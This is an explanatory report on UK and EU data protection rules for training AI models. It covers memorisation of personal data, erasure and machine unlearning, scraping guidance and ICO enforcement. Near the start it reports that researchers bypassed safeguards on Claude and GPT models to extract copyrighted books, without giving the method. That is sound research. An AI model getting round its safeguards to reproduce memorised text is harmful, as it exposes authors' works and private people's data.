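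Researchers often measure memorisation with books because they can compare the output with a known text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 downloadable models on 50 books, estimating how likely each model was to reproduce short passages word for word. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel.

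Companies that offer a model only through their own service can add safeguards against this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in *Extracting books from production language models*, measuring how much of a book each would produce in long, nearly word-for-word passages. For the first Harry Potter novel, the highest figures were 95.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers had to bypass safeguards on the Claude and GPT models, but not on the other two. The test settings varied between models, so the figures aren't a fair ranking, and all four companies have since released newer models.

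These figures say little about how often a model memorises a private person's details. Passages from Harry Potter appear all over the web, while a runner's finishing time may appear once. The rate for personal data must be far lower, but it applies to a very large number of pages. Suppose a filter leaves 10 million pages with personal data in a dataset, and the model memorises the personal data on one in every 100,000 of them (an invented rate):

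10 million ÷ 100,000 = 100 pages

That is a tiny share of the dataset, but it would matter a great deal to the woman hiding from her ex-partner if the newsletter with her new address were one of the 100.

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found that adding some people's details to the training data could increase memorisation of other people's details by as much as 7.5 times. Removing details could also cause a model to memorise other personal details that it hadn't memorised before. A developer that deletes one person's data and retrains therefore can't assume that everyone else's risk stays the same.

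### Does the model itself contain personal data?

Stan confirms that the ICO's report takes a position on this question, but doesn't say what it is.

The argument that a trained model contains no personal data is that it contains only weights, which describe patterns across the whole dataset, and nobody can look up a person in them. On this view, personal data appears only when the model produces an answer, so the developer has to deal with the answers but not the model itself.

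The argument that a trained model can contain personal data is that the format shouldn't matter. An encrypted customer list has no readable names either, but it is still personal data for a company that has the key. The usual legal test is whether someone could identify a person by means that are reasonably likely to be used. If people can get a tenant's phone number out of a model without extraordinary effort, it makes little sense to say the model doesn't contain it.

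The case for "yes" is stronger, at least for models from which people have extracted personal data. But the answer could differ between models, and from person to person for the same model. For example, a model might contain a councillor's statement quoted on hundreds of sites, but nothing about any of the runners.

The ICO probably accepts that a trained model can contain personal data, since it warned in October that people can extract passwords and email signatures. SC Media UK's *UK privacy watchdog secures AI company commitments on data protection* also mentions concern that people could extract "sensitive training data", though "sensitive" there may refer to passwords and not to special category data. But if a model has memorised someone's diagnosis, the developer has an Article 9 problem for as long as it keeps the model.

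A "yes" would also affect other organisations. A business that downloads one of DeepSeek's models and runs it on its own computers might need a lawful basis for holding any personal data the model has memorised. The business would have no practical way to find out what that data was.

### Access and correction

If a model contains someone's personal data, that person can in principle ask for a copy of that data. But a developer can't search a model as it would search a customer database. It could prompt the model for information about the person, but the output might be invented or might describe someone else with the same name. Since the 2025 Act, the law has required only a reasonable and proportionate search, which gives the developer some protection.

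Some developers would prefer to rely on Article 11, the exception for people they can't identify. The ICO requires a case-by-case assessment, so Slaughter and May's *ICO gen AI consultation response 5 things you need to know* concludes that Article 11 isn't the "panacea" some respondents suggested.

Extra information from the person could make a request about a model much easier to answer. "What does your model know about me?" is almost impossible to answer, but if the tenant sends a link to the landlord thread and asks whether the model can reproduce it, the developer has a specific text to test. If the model fails to reproduce the thread, that wouldn't prove it had memorised nothing, but reporting the result would be more useful than refusing the request.

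Correction is harder. Suppose a newspaper reports a man's conviction for fraud and a court later overturns it. The developer can correct the article in its dataset, but a model that has already learned to connect the man with the fraud may keep repeating the claim. Further training on reports of the successful appeal might help, but it would not guarantee that the old claim never reappears.

### Three ways to respond to an erasure request

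A person can ask a developer to erase their data if, for example, the developer used it unlawfully or the person has successfully objected to its use. The developer normally has a month to respond.

The ICO's general guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the October report, says that erasing data in a model may mean retraining the model without that data or deleting the model. It adds that this needn't be too expensive for an organisation that manages its models well. That is realistic for a bank whose credit-scoring model takes an afternoon to train, but training a foundation model can take months and cost tens of millions of pounds or more.

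Developers have therefore looked for cheaper methods. Machine unlearning adjusts a finished model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Output suppression blocks certain answers without changing the weights.

| Method | What it removes | What may remain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the data | Everything the model learned from the deleted pages | Copies the developer failed to find, and older versions of the model | Very high for each request, but small if the developer waits for its next model |
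| Machine unlearning | Some or most of the model's ability to reproduce the data | Traces that a later change to the model may bring back | Moderate, plus testing and possible damage to related knowledge |
| Output suppression | Nothing from the model | All of the memorised data | Low, but the developer must maintain the filter and may block harmless answers |

Unlearning can fail in ways that an ordinary test wouldn't detect. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models after unlearning and again after quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's general usefulness, the models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before quantization and 83% after the strongest quantization tested. Unlearning had apparently changed many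 weights so slightly that rounding them cancelled the change.

People routinely compress downloadable models to run them on cheaper hardware, so developers who use unlearning to remove personal data from these models should repeat their tests on compressed versions. They also can't recall copies that people downloaded before the unlearning.

The ICO said in 2024 that suppression isn't equivalent to deletion. But suppression is fast, which matters to someone in danger. The woman in the parish newsletter would benefit most if the developer put a filter on her address that day, then deleted the newsletter from the dataset before training the next model. If tests show that the current model has memorised the address, the developer could also try unlearning.

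That combination is sensible, but it may not satisfy the law. If the next model is eight months away, the personal data could stay in the current one long after the deadline for responding. Developers also tend to keep selling older models after releasing a new one, because customers have built products on the older ones.

### Candour or tolerance?

Privacy Laws & Business reports that the ICO acknowledged that complying is technically difficult and said it was raising the limits of the law with the government. The ICO added that a solution would require "ongoing collaboration between industry, regulators and Government".

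The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had already called for evidence on data regulation and AI. Privacy International, a campaign group, responded in September 2026 with *PI’s response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. Nothing in the coverage connects the call for evidence with the problems the ICO is raising.

The ICO's statement can be read as an honest admission. Nobody has a reliable and affordable way to delete one person's data from a large model, so no developer could comply if a regulator demanded it within a month. If the ICO pretended otherwise, companies might promise deletion but only filter the model's outputs. Admitting the problem gives ministers a reason to act and researchers a reason to work on better methods.

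On a less generous reading, the ICO is tolerating unlawful processing. Article 9 already applies, and a developer that has no condition for processing the health data in its crawl is breaking the law now, whatever the government decides later. The developers also created much of the difficulty by scraping the web before they knew how to remove people's data from a model. A small clinic that lost control of its patients' records couldn't expect much sympathy if its excuse was that it didn't know how to delete them from the database it had chosen.

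The law allows for technical difficulty in some duties but not in others. The duty of data protection by design takes account of "the state of the art" and "the cost of implementation", so a developer can properly argue that a safeguard doesn't exist yet or costs too much. Articles 6 and 9 make no such allowance, so a company without a condition for using special category data can't justify using it on the grounds that it is hard to filter out.

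The honest reading is therefore more convincing for erasure from trained models, where the technical limit is real, than for the collection of sensitive data. Developers can't remove every sensitive sentence from a crawl, but they can already choose not to crawl a forum for people with HIV.

Ministers could change the law on sensitive data without a new Act, because the Data Protection Act 2018 lets them add detailed conditions by regulations, with Parliament's approval. A narrow condition might cover only the sensitive data that remains after a developer has excluded obvious sources and tested its filters. A broad condition for "AI development" would make existing crawls easier to defend without adding any protection for the people whose data they contain.

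## How do the UK expectations differ from those of EU regulators?

The UK inherited its data protection law from the EU, so a developer faces almost the same three tests in both. Jameson compared the ICO's October expectations with the guidance of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The two broadly align, but they differ in practical detail, documentation requirements and the treatment of special category data.

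### The EDPB's three texts

The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models in December 2024. Ireland's regulator had asked whether companies could train AI on personal data without breaching EU law, and the EDPB's answer left national regulators some leeway (Euronews, 2024). The EDPB confirmed that legitimate interests can be a valid basis for training and deploying models if companies have appropriate safeguards. It gave examples of safeguards but didn't prescribe any (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU Privacy Regulators Confirm That Legitimate Interest Is a Valid Legal Basis*, 2024).

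The draft Guidelines 03/2026, on web scraping for generative AI, are much more detailed. The EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026. Reed Smith didn't expect a final version before the end of the year (*EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, 2026), so the details could still change. The guidelines apply only to private organisations that scrape other people's websites or train on data that someone else has scraped. A company that trains on its own users' chats has to consult the other two texts.

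The third text is the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which became final on 10 November, a month after the ICO's report. The guidelines cover legitimate interests in every industry. They have separate sections on seven situations, including fraud prevention, direct marketing and children's data, but none on AI training. A developer must therefore apply the general tests and use the other two texts for anything specific to AI.

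### Purpose: the EU may accept a vaguer answer

The EDPB distinguishes a company's interest, which is the benefit it hopes to gain, from its purpose, which is what it uses the data for. *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* (Wery, 2026) repeats the EDPB's example of a company whose interest is promoting its products and whose purpose is direct marketing. For Pellworth, the imaginary chatbot company, the interest is selling a writing assistant and the purpose is training a text model.

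In the scraping draft, the EDPB requires an interest to be lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real rather than speculative. "Developing the service of a conversational agent to assist users" can qualify. If a developer hasn't decided how people will use a general-purpose model, the EDPB recommends stating whether the objective of developing it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for use inside or outside the organisation.

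A developer could describe its legitimate interest to an EU regulator in one sentence: "We are building this model to sell to other companies." That would probably not satisfy the ICO, which expects a developer to be more specific about what the model is for. This difference may matter less in practice, because an EU regulator would still struggle to judge whether the developer needed data from a particular forum for such a broad purpose.

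### Necessity: the ICO asks about licensing, the EDPB about the crawl

Under the final Guidelines 1/2024, processing fails the necessity test if the company could reasonably achieve its interest "just as effectively" while restricting people's rights less. That wording helps developers such as Pellworth, whose invented tests showed that licensed text alone was clearly less effective than a mix that included scraped pages.

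The ICO expects a developer to produce that sort of evidence about other ways of collecting data, and it gave licensing particular attention in 2024. The EDPB's discussion of less intrusive options in its scraping draft mentions a narrower crawl, synthetic data and pseudonymised data (data in which codes or placeholders replace names and other direct identifiers), but not licensing.

The EDPB is more prescriptive than the ICO about crawling. It says that before collecting data, a developer should set precise criteria, filter out unnecessary categories such as bank transactions and location data, and exclude sites used mainly by minors. The developer should also avoid sites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through robots.txt (a file of instructions to crawlers) or a CAPTCHA. The EDPB adds that the absence of a robots.txt file does not count as consent on behalf of a site's users.

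### Balancing: what the website told people

Both regulators weigh the sensitivity of the data, the likely harm and what people would reasonably expect. The EDPB also considers a "chilling effect", meaning that people may censor themselves if they think companies are collecting everything they post.

The EDPB's draft ties people's reasonable expectations closely to the website they post on. The EDPB thinks users can reasonably expect AI developers to copy their posts if the platform is freely accessible, doesn't ban scraping and warns them that it may happen, but not if the platform blocks crawlers and forbids AI training. This rule is fairly simple, but it is generous to developers. A warning in a platform's terms tells people little about which companies will copy their posts, and the EDPB accepts elsewhere in the draft that informing people of something isn't enough to make them expect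 it.

The draft also describes a developer that would generally pass the balancing test. This developer uses only freely accessible pages whose content the people concerned have manifestly made public, and it respects copyright. It also limits memorisation, restricts problematic outputs, helps people to exercise their rights and publishes its sources. Few large crawls would fit this description, because they also collect pages about people who didn't publish them, such as the fun run results and the tenant's thread about the landlord.

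The November guidelines may have superseded the July draft's position on safeguards. In July the EDPB warned developers not to confuse extra mitigating measures with those the law already requires. According to Wery, the final Guidelines 1/2024 require companies to consider the benefits of the processing and the safeguards that the GDPR already imposes. The two positions are compatible if required safeguards count in the first assessment of the risk and a developer needs extra ones only if people's interests still prevail. It would help if the EDPB clarified this in the final scraping guidelines.

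Wery also reports that regulators should not unduly replace a company's assessment with their own if the company acted reasonably. He treats the extent of this deference as the main open question. Even so, the possibility of deference gives developers a good reason to write a careful LIA, because a regulator would struggle to defer to undocumented reasoning.

### Documentation and public notices

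Like the ICO, the EDPB expects companies to assess and document the three tests before they start processing. The EDPB published a flowchart for this with its final guidelines.

The UK and EU regulators differ most clearly on what a developer that scrapes data should publish. The ICO has asked for accessible, specific information and for evidence that transparency measures work, while the EDPB gives more detail about what the information should contain. The EDPB says a developer that can't inform people individually should publish a precise indication of its sources and describe its crawler. If a complete list of sources would take disproportionate effort, the developer should list as many as possible, describe the types it has left out and explain why. The EDPB regards a searchable list of web addresses, with dates of collection, as good practice.

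It also limits when a developer can cite the number of people involved as a reason not to contact them individually. A developer that scrapes 20 years of forum posts without direct identifiers needn't write to everyone. But if it fine-tunes a model on recent discussions among 5,000 people in a closed group and has their names and email addresses, it should notify each of them.

### When a model counts as anonymous

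In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB concluded that whether a model is anonymous must be assessed case by case. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract training data about a person directly from the model, and that a user could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

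If testers can extract the tenant's phone number from a model in an afternoon, the developer can't call that model anonymous, even if its chatbot normally refuses to give out phone numbers. A developer that claims anonymity also needs records of its tests and its measures to limit memorisation. If a regulator can't confirm the claim from those records, it may find a breach of the accountability principle.

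If a model trained unlawfully still contains personal data, that breach may make later use of the model unlawful too, and another company should check how the developer trained it before deploying it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later operation, although the developer remains liable for the training. In serious cases, regulators can order the developer to delete the dataset or even the model.

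The ICO probably agrees that some models contain personal data, but press accounts of its October report don't explain how it decides which ones do. A developer that wants a detailed test therefore has to use the EDPB's.

### Sensitive data and the search engine case

The biggest difference may concern special category data that a developer collects unintentionally. The EDPB has proposed an approach to such data based on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the EU's highest court.

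The case concerned four people who wanted Google to remove links from the results of searches for their names. Some of the linked pages contained sensitive data or details of criminal proceedings. The court refused to exempt search engines from Article 9, but held that the prohibition applied to them only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine has to consider whether a page contains health data when someone asks it to remove the link, but it doesn't have to check every page on the web in advance.

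The EDPB thinks this reasoning could extend to scraping for AI training, case by case, if the developer meets four conditions. The right-hand column of the table shows how they apply to a general crawl.

| The EDPB's condition | How a general crawl might fare |
|---|---|
| The processing has relevant similarities with a search engine's | Doubtful: both involve crawling, but a model generates new text |
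| The developer processes sensitive data only incidentally and residually, never intentionally | Plausible for a gardening forum, hard to argue for a patient forum |
| It is difficult or impossible to assess whether, and how far, the data includes sensitive data, and so to prevent its collection | Plausible for stray remarks, weak for sites about an illness |
| The developer takes measures within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities to prevent the spread of sensitive data | Depends on the developer's filters and tests |

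Under the fourth condition, the developer must set precise criteria and filters before the crawl and exclude sites likely to contain sensitive data. After the crawl, it must delete any sensitive data as soon as it identifies it, including when a person's request plausibly indicates that the data is sensitive. It must also test whether people can extract such data from the model, and add output filters. Once the model is in use, whoever runs it must constantly monitor its output and fix any leaks. The EDPB also wants developers to consider machine unlearning in the longer term.

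If a developer meets all four conditions, the Article 9 prohibition covers only what the developer could realistically control, but this is not a general exemption. If the developer fails a condition and has no other legal ground, scraping the sensitive data is unlawful.

The comparison with search engines is the weakest part of the proposal, because the court's solution depended on a remedy that developers don't have. When the man with HIV complains, a search engine can stop showing the link the same day. A developer can delete his post from its dataset, but the EDPB admits that personal data can't easily be deleted from a trained model.

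Critics disagree about how to fix this. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB for acknowledging what developers can't know and what models can't unlearn, but objects that its requirements don't always reflect those limits. EPIC, a US privacy group, wants the EDPB to protect people more strongly. Both have a point, because an exception is useless if nobody can meet its conditions, but one that is too easy to meet would reward developers for building models they can't correct.

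The ICO may be less receptive to the search engine analogy. In 2024 it doubted that search engine cases apply to generative AI, but it was discussing the lawful basis for scraping and may take a different view of Article 9. If it raised the same objection there, that a model does more than index information, the EDPB's first condition would not be met.

A developer could still make the argument in a British court. The EU court ruled before the UK left the EU's legal system, so its judgment remains part of UK case law, although the higher courts can depart from it. The EDPB's reading of the judgment has no such status in the UK.

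### Ireland's parallel exercise

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is their lead regulator in the EU. In September 2026, two weeks before the ICO's report, the DPC published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a review of its own supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025.

The DPC engaged with companies on roughly 180 AI products and services in those years, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. AI accounts for 25% of its engagement with companies, and generative AI for 79% of that, or about a fifth of the total. The ICO chose 11 developers, but that number isn't comparable with the DPC's 180 products and services because one developer can have dozens of products.

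The DPC names transparency and the use of legitimate interests for AI training as critical areas of focus. By its own assessment, its supervision has led to significant improvements on lawful basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. The last two weren't among the ICO's five topics.

The DPC considered documentation enough of a problem to include a chapter on good practice and "common pitfalls", separate from its chapter on legal basis. Its published summary doesn't list or count the individual faults, so readers can't tell from it whether Irish and British officials kept finding the same gaps in companies' LIAs.

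The two exercises differ more in timing. The DPC describes its supervision as voluntary and tries to influence products before companies start processing data. A recommendation at that point can keep a source out of the first crawl. The ICO was examining developers that already had models on the market, so a better LIA could mostly affect their next models.

Most of the DPC's engagements ended in recommendations, but the regulator says it is ready to intervene urgently. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to suspend that processing.

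### The proposal to change the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It would add an article to the GDPR confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, where appropriate. They would still have to carry out the balancing test, and people would get an unconditional right to object.

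That article would mostly confirm what the EDPB already accepts, but it would strengthen the right to object. A second, more important change would add a condition to Article 9 for sensitive data that remains in a dataset or model despite the developer's efforts to avoid it. Developers would have to remove any such data they found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, stop it from reaching outputs or other people. They would then no longer need to compare themselves to search engines.

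The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a joint opinion on the proposed GDPR changes in February 2026. The changes don't appear to have become law by mid-November. In October Jameson still found no Article 9 condition that applied neatly to model development, and the EDPB's final guidelines don't include AI in their sections on contexts taken from the GDPR. The package also included a separate proposal to amend the EU's AI Act, so news that a "Digital Omnibus" is in force doesn't mean the GDPR has changed. Changes to the EU's GDPR wouldn't apply in the UK.

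### Adapting an assessment for the other regulator

A developer with an EU assessment would first need to make its purpose more specific for the ICO, replacing "a commercial model for external customers" with a statement of what the model will do and for whom. It would then need evidence that licensed data and other collection methods weren't suitable, since an EU assessment might cover only how to narrow the crawl. The ICO would also want proof that the safeguards materially reduce risk, and that people can find and understand the public notice. If the developer had relied on *GC and Others* for sensitive data, it should look for a condition in the UK's version of Article 9 and record the search engine argument only as a fallback.

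In the other direction, Pellworth's revised assessment already covers its product, its alternatives and its filters. For EU regulators it would need to:

- state its commercial interest separately from its purpose of training a model
- check whether each forum on its list blocks crawlers or forbids AI training, and drop those that do
- leave out pages that people can see only after logging in
- publish its sources and explain any omissions
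- test whether people can extract personal data from the model, particularly if it wants to call the model anonymous
- go through the four conditions for sensitive data, with evidence for each

The last item would cause Pellworth the most trouble. Pellworth reviewed its list of forums by hand, which is good practice under both regimes. But after that review, it can't easily claim it couldn't tell that a forum about disability benefits would be full of health data. It would have to drop that forum or find another legal ground for using it.

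## Can the ICO enforce its expectations and the developers' commitments?

The ICO couldn't fine Pellworth just for ignoring its October report. It would have to show that Pellworth had broken the UK GDPR. A company that ignores the report may well be breaking the law too, but it can dispute the ICO's interpretation, and the tribunals and courts have the final say.

### What is binding?

| Document | Legal force | If a developer departs from it |
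|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Binding | The ICO can order changes or impose a fine, and people can sue |
| Expectations in the October report | The ICO's interpretation of the law | The ICO may investigate, but has to establish a breach of the law |
| A developer's commitment | Apparently a promise made during supervision | The ICO can act only if the developer is also breaking the law |
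| Planned code on AI and automated decision-making | None yet | Once the code is in force, a departure would count as evidence but would not be a breach in itself |

Some of the ICO's expectations are harder to dispute than others. Article 6 plainly requires a lawful basis. But it doesn't mention licensing, so a developer could argue that it can show its processing is "necessary" with less evidence about licensed data than the ICO wants, and a tribunal might agree.

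The report also constrains the ICO, which would struggle to justify fining a developer for doing what its own published position recommended.

The commitments seem to be the weakest of these documents. Privacy Laws & Business reports only that Apple "has said it will update" its LIA, and neither that article nor Poireault mentions a signed undertaking. The ICO has sometimes asked organisations to sign undertakings and published them, but even those have no statutory force. Competition law, unlike data protection law, lets the regulator accept legally binding commitments. In 2022 the UK's competition regulator accepted them from Google about tracking in its Chrome browser, and an outside trustee monitored them.

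If Apple never updated its LIA, the ICO couldn't fine it for breaking a promise, but it could demand the document and decide that Apple had failed to demonstrate a lawful basis. Apple promised in 2026 to describe its filters, so it couldn't plausibly claim in 2028 that it didn't know it should. The broken promise would count against Apple in setting a fine, because the ICO considers negligence and cooperation.

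### What the statutory code would add

A statutory code has more weight than ordinary guidance. The ICO drafts it and consults on it, a panel reviews it, and Parliament has 40 days to reject it. Once it is in force, courts, tribunals and the ICO must take any relevant part of it into account. If the ICO used the code to tell developers to test their filters on a random sample of pages, and Pellworth hadn't done so, Pellworth could still argue that it had complied with the law in another way. But the tribunal would have to consider the code, whereas it could disregard the October report.

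The code has taken longer than some lawyers expected. Early in 2026, Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* predicted it for that year. In October, Poireault described it as still forthcoming and reported that the ICO would use responses to its call for evidence on AI agents to help develop it. That call closed on 20 November, so the code is very unlikely to take effect before 2027. It is unclear how much the code will cover training data, since automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, are a different subject.

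### From a request for documents to a fine

Suppose a former employee tells the ICO that Pellworth's filter leaves most home addresses in its training data.

The ICO could begin with an information notice, which would oblige Pellworth to hand over its LIA and test results. If Pellworth refused, the ICO could fine it or ask a court to order it to comply. Knowingly giving a false answer to an information notice is a crime. That offence doesn't cover statements made in an ordinary letter or meeting, so a company takes less legal risk when it gives the ICO informal assurances. Companies still have a general duty to cooperate with the ICO on request.

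An assessment notice goes further, allowing the ICO to enter Pellworth's offices, inspect its documents and equipment, and watch how it processes data. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the ICO can also require a company to pay for a report by an approved expert, and can summon people to interviews. These powers would suit a dispute about a filter well, because an expert could test Pellworth's software directly even if the ICO had no engineers to spare.

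If the ICO found a breach, it could issue an enforcement notice ordering Pellworth to fix the filter, delete the addresses or stop using the data. In principle, an order could also cover a trained model that contains personal data. The ICO normally sends a preliminary notice first so that the company can respond.

In October 2023 the ICO sent a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap, the owner of Snapchat, because it thought Snap had not properly assessed the risks of its My AI chatbot, particularly to children. Snap rewrote its data protection impact assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a final notice or a fine. This is probably the closest precedent for enforcement over a poor LIA. The case suggests that a formal threat can produce a better assessment quite quickly, but that a company may escape punishment by improving it after the ICO objects.

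The last step is a penalty notice. The ICO must first tell the company that it intends to impose a fine and consider its response. For the most serious breaches, including having no lawful basis, the maximum is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes:

£17.5 million ÷ 4% = £437.5 million

If Pellworth had a turnover of £30 million, its maximum fine would be £17.5 million, more than half its annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of £200 billion, the maximum would be £8 billion. A lower maximum of £8.7 million or 2% of turnover applies to breaches of some other duties, including impact assessments and data protection by design.

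Actual fines can be far smaller. In 2019 the ICO said it intended to fine British Airways £183 million over a data breach, but in 2020 it fined the airline £20 million. Companies can also appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can reconsider the facts as well as the law. While an appeal is pending, the company usually doesn't have to pay the fine or obey an enforcement notice, unless the ICO has marked the notice as urgent. Pellworth could therefore keep using the addresses for months.

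### Does the ICO's power reach foreign companies?

Most of the ten developers have their headquarters abroad. The UK GDPR covers a company with no UK establishment if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the UK, or to monitoring their behaviour there.

The main case on this concerns Clearview AI, an American firm that also scraped the web, copying billions of photographs to build a face-search database. The ICO fined it £7.55 million in May 2022. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction, because only foreign law enforcement and security bodies used Clearview's service. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in 2025 and sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's challenge. The appeal was about jurisdiction, although the headline in *Data privacy newsletter November 2025* (2025) says the Upper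 Tribunal upheld the fine.

The Upper Tribunal interpreted "monitoring" broadly. A company can be monitoring people without actively watching them if its software collects, sorts and stores their data so that somebody may later use it to profile them, even if a customer does the profiling.

The ruling helps the ICO with DeepSeek, but doesn't settle the matter. DeepSeek offers a chatbot to people in the UK, so the law clearly covers what it does with their conversations. The law less clearly covers a runner who has never used the chatbot but whose name DeepSeek scraped from the fun run results. The ICO could argue that the training relates to a service DeepSeek offers to everyone in the UK, including the runner. It could also argue that scraping is monitoring, but Clearview built its database to identify individuals, and a developer that trains a chatbot on ordinary text doesn't have that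 aim.

Even if the ICO won, it might not be able to collect a fine. Google and Amazon have large British businesses, so they can't easily ignore one. DeepSeek may have little in the UK for the ICO to seize, and foreign courts are generally reluctant to enforce another country's penalties. An order to withdraw a model would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

In January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. So the ICO did quite well to get any commitment from DeepSeek in 2026, though the commitment's value depends on what DeepSeek agreed to.

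### The formal investigation of X and xAI

The ICO is treating Grok differently. Poireault reports that it is formally investigating X.AI LLC, which develops Grok, and X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that runs the social network X in Europe. The ICO is examining how they processed personal data in connection with Grok, and Grok's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and videos.

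Unlike supervision, an investigation can end in a finding that a company broke the law. Such a finding would help other developers see how the law applies to a real model, and would be especially useful if a tribunal upheld it. But the Grok case may not answer many questions about LIAs for training. The ICO could decide it entirely on whether the companies should have stopped Grok from undressing people in photographs, without considering whether xAI needed to scrape forum posts.

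Stan reported that the investigation was still under way on 8 October, eight months after it began. The ICO doesn't appear to have announced an outcome since.

Two other cases about Grok are easy to confuse with it. The communications regulator Ofcom (2026), which enforces the Online Safety Act, gave an update on its own Grok investigation in mid-October. The Labour MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*. Her claim doesn't depend on either regulator.

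People whose data a developer has scraped can also go to court, but few are likely to. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a case under the previous data protection law, the UK Supreme Court rejected a mass claim for compensation that didn't prove damage to each person. A runner whose finishing time is in a training dataset would find it hard to prove any damage, and a lawyer would cost far more than the runner could win.

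### What engagement achieved at Meta and LinkedIn

The best evidence of what the ICO can achieve without formal powers comes from two disputes about training on users' posts.

In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on the public posts of British adults on Facebook and Instagram, after the ICO passed on users' concerns. In September Meta announced that it would go ahead, having made its objection form simpler and easier to find and given people longer to object. The ICO stressed that it had not approved the training, and that Meta was responsible for showing that it complied with the law.

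The same month, LinkedIn suspended training on its UK users' data after the ICO raised concerns. A year later, LinkedIn announced that it would resume in November 2025, with an opt-out.

The pauses, which the ICO later cited as a benefit of its engagement, lasted about three months at Meta and more than a year at LinkedIn. Meanwhile, the companies couldn't use British users' posts for the training in question, and Meta's users got a better chance to object before it began.

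But both companies eventually trained on people's posts. The ICO changed when and how they did this, and apparently had no effect on whether they did it.

These cases may make engagement look more effective than it would be for scraped data. Meta's plan was public, and the company needed its users' trust. A developer that scrapes forums may finish its crawl before the ICO hears about it, and the people in the data have no account with the developer to close in protest.

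### Is engagement the right approach?

One argument for informal engagement is that it can be faster than formal enforcement. More than three years passed between Clearview's fine and the ruling that the ICO had jurisdiction to impose it, while Meta paused its plan within weeks of announcing it. The exercise behind the October report was slower. It began in 2025, and some companies still hadn't made their changes when the ICO published the report, but it dealt with ten developers at once. Ten formal cases against some of the world's richest companies could have occupied the ICO's lawyers for years.

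Engagement also gives the ICO information. An engineer is more likely to admit that a filter misses 27 addresses in every 100 bad pages if doing so won't immediately lead to a fine. The ICO can then use what it learns from one company to question the next, and can alert the government to problems common to all of them.

Formal action can also be quick, which weakens the argument from speed. When the Irish regulator took X to court over Grok, X agreed within a couple of days to suspend the training, according to DAC Beachcroft. X made that undertaking permanent in September 2024. A company that breaks an undertaking to a court risks being in contempt, which is far more serious than failing to meet a regulator's expectations.

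The strongest objection to engagement is that the developers have so far faced no penalty for past conduct; the October coverage reports none for any of the ten. If a company trained for years without a good LIA and then wrote one when the ICO asked, it kept the model and whatever money the model earned. A competitor that spent money on licences and careful filtering would have been better off doing the same. The ICO could still penalise past breaches, and nothing in the coverage suggests that it has promised not to. But A&O Shearman reported that the ICO had already warned in December 2024 that it would not shy away from "taking action when [its] regulatory expectations are ignored", and its announcement nearly two years later was about commitments.

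Secrecy is another problem. The ten LIAs aren't public, and a freedom of information request for one would probably fail, because the Data Protection Act 2018 restricts what ICO staff can disclose about the businesses they deal with. The ICO says it is monitoring the developers' progress, but that makes it the only judge of whether the commitments have worked, and it has an interest in concluding that they have because it negotiated them.

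Poireault and Privacy Laws & Business quote only the ICO on the commitments, so readers cannot compare its account of what was promised with the developers' own. The articles also include no views from privacy groups or from the writers and publishers who argued in 2024 that scraping was unnecessary.

In November 2025, more than 70 campaign groups, academics and lawyers asked a parliamentary committee to look into what they called a collapse in the ICO's enforcement. They wrote after the ICO decided not to formally investigate the Ministry of Defence over a leak of Afghans' personal details. Their letter wasn't about AI, but the ICO has shown the same preference for persuasion over formal action in its work with developers.

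In June 2026, the ICO was criticised for how it handles complaints from the public. The criticism raises doubts about its capacity, though not directly about the quality of its AI report. If the tenant complains that a developer has ignored an objection, the ICO doesn't have to decide whether the developer broke the law. The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2023, in a case brought by Ben Delo, that the ICO has wide discretion over how far to investigate each complaint. With limited staff, it may reasonably prioritise the ten developers over a complaint about one forum thread. But complaints are one of the few ways it could discover that a developer's new objection form doesn't work.

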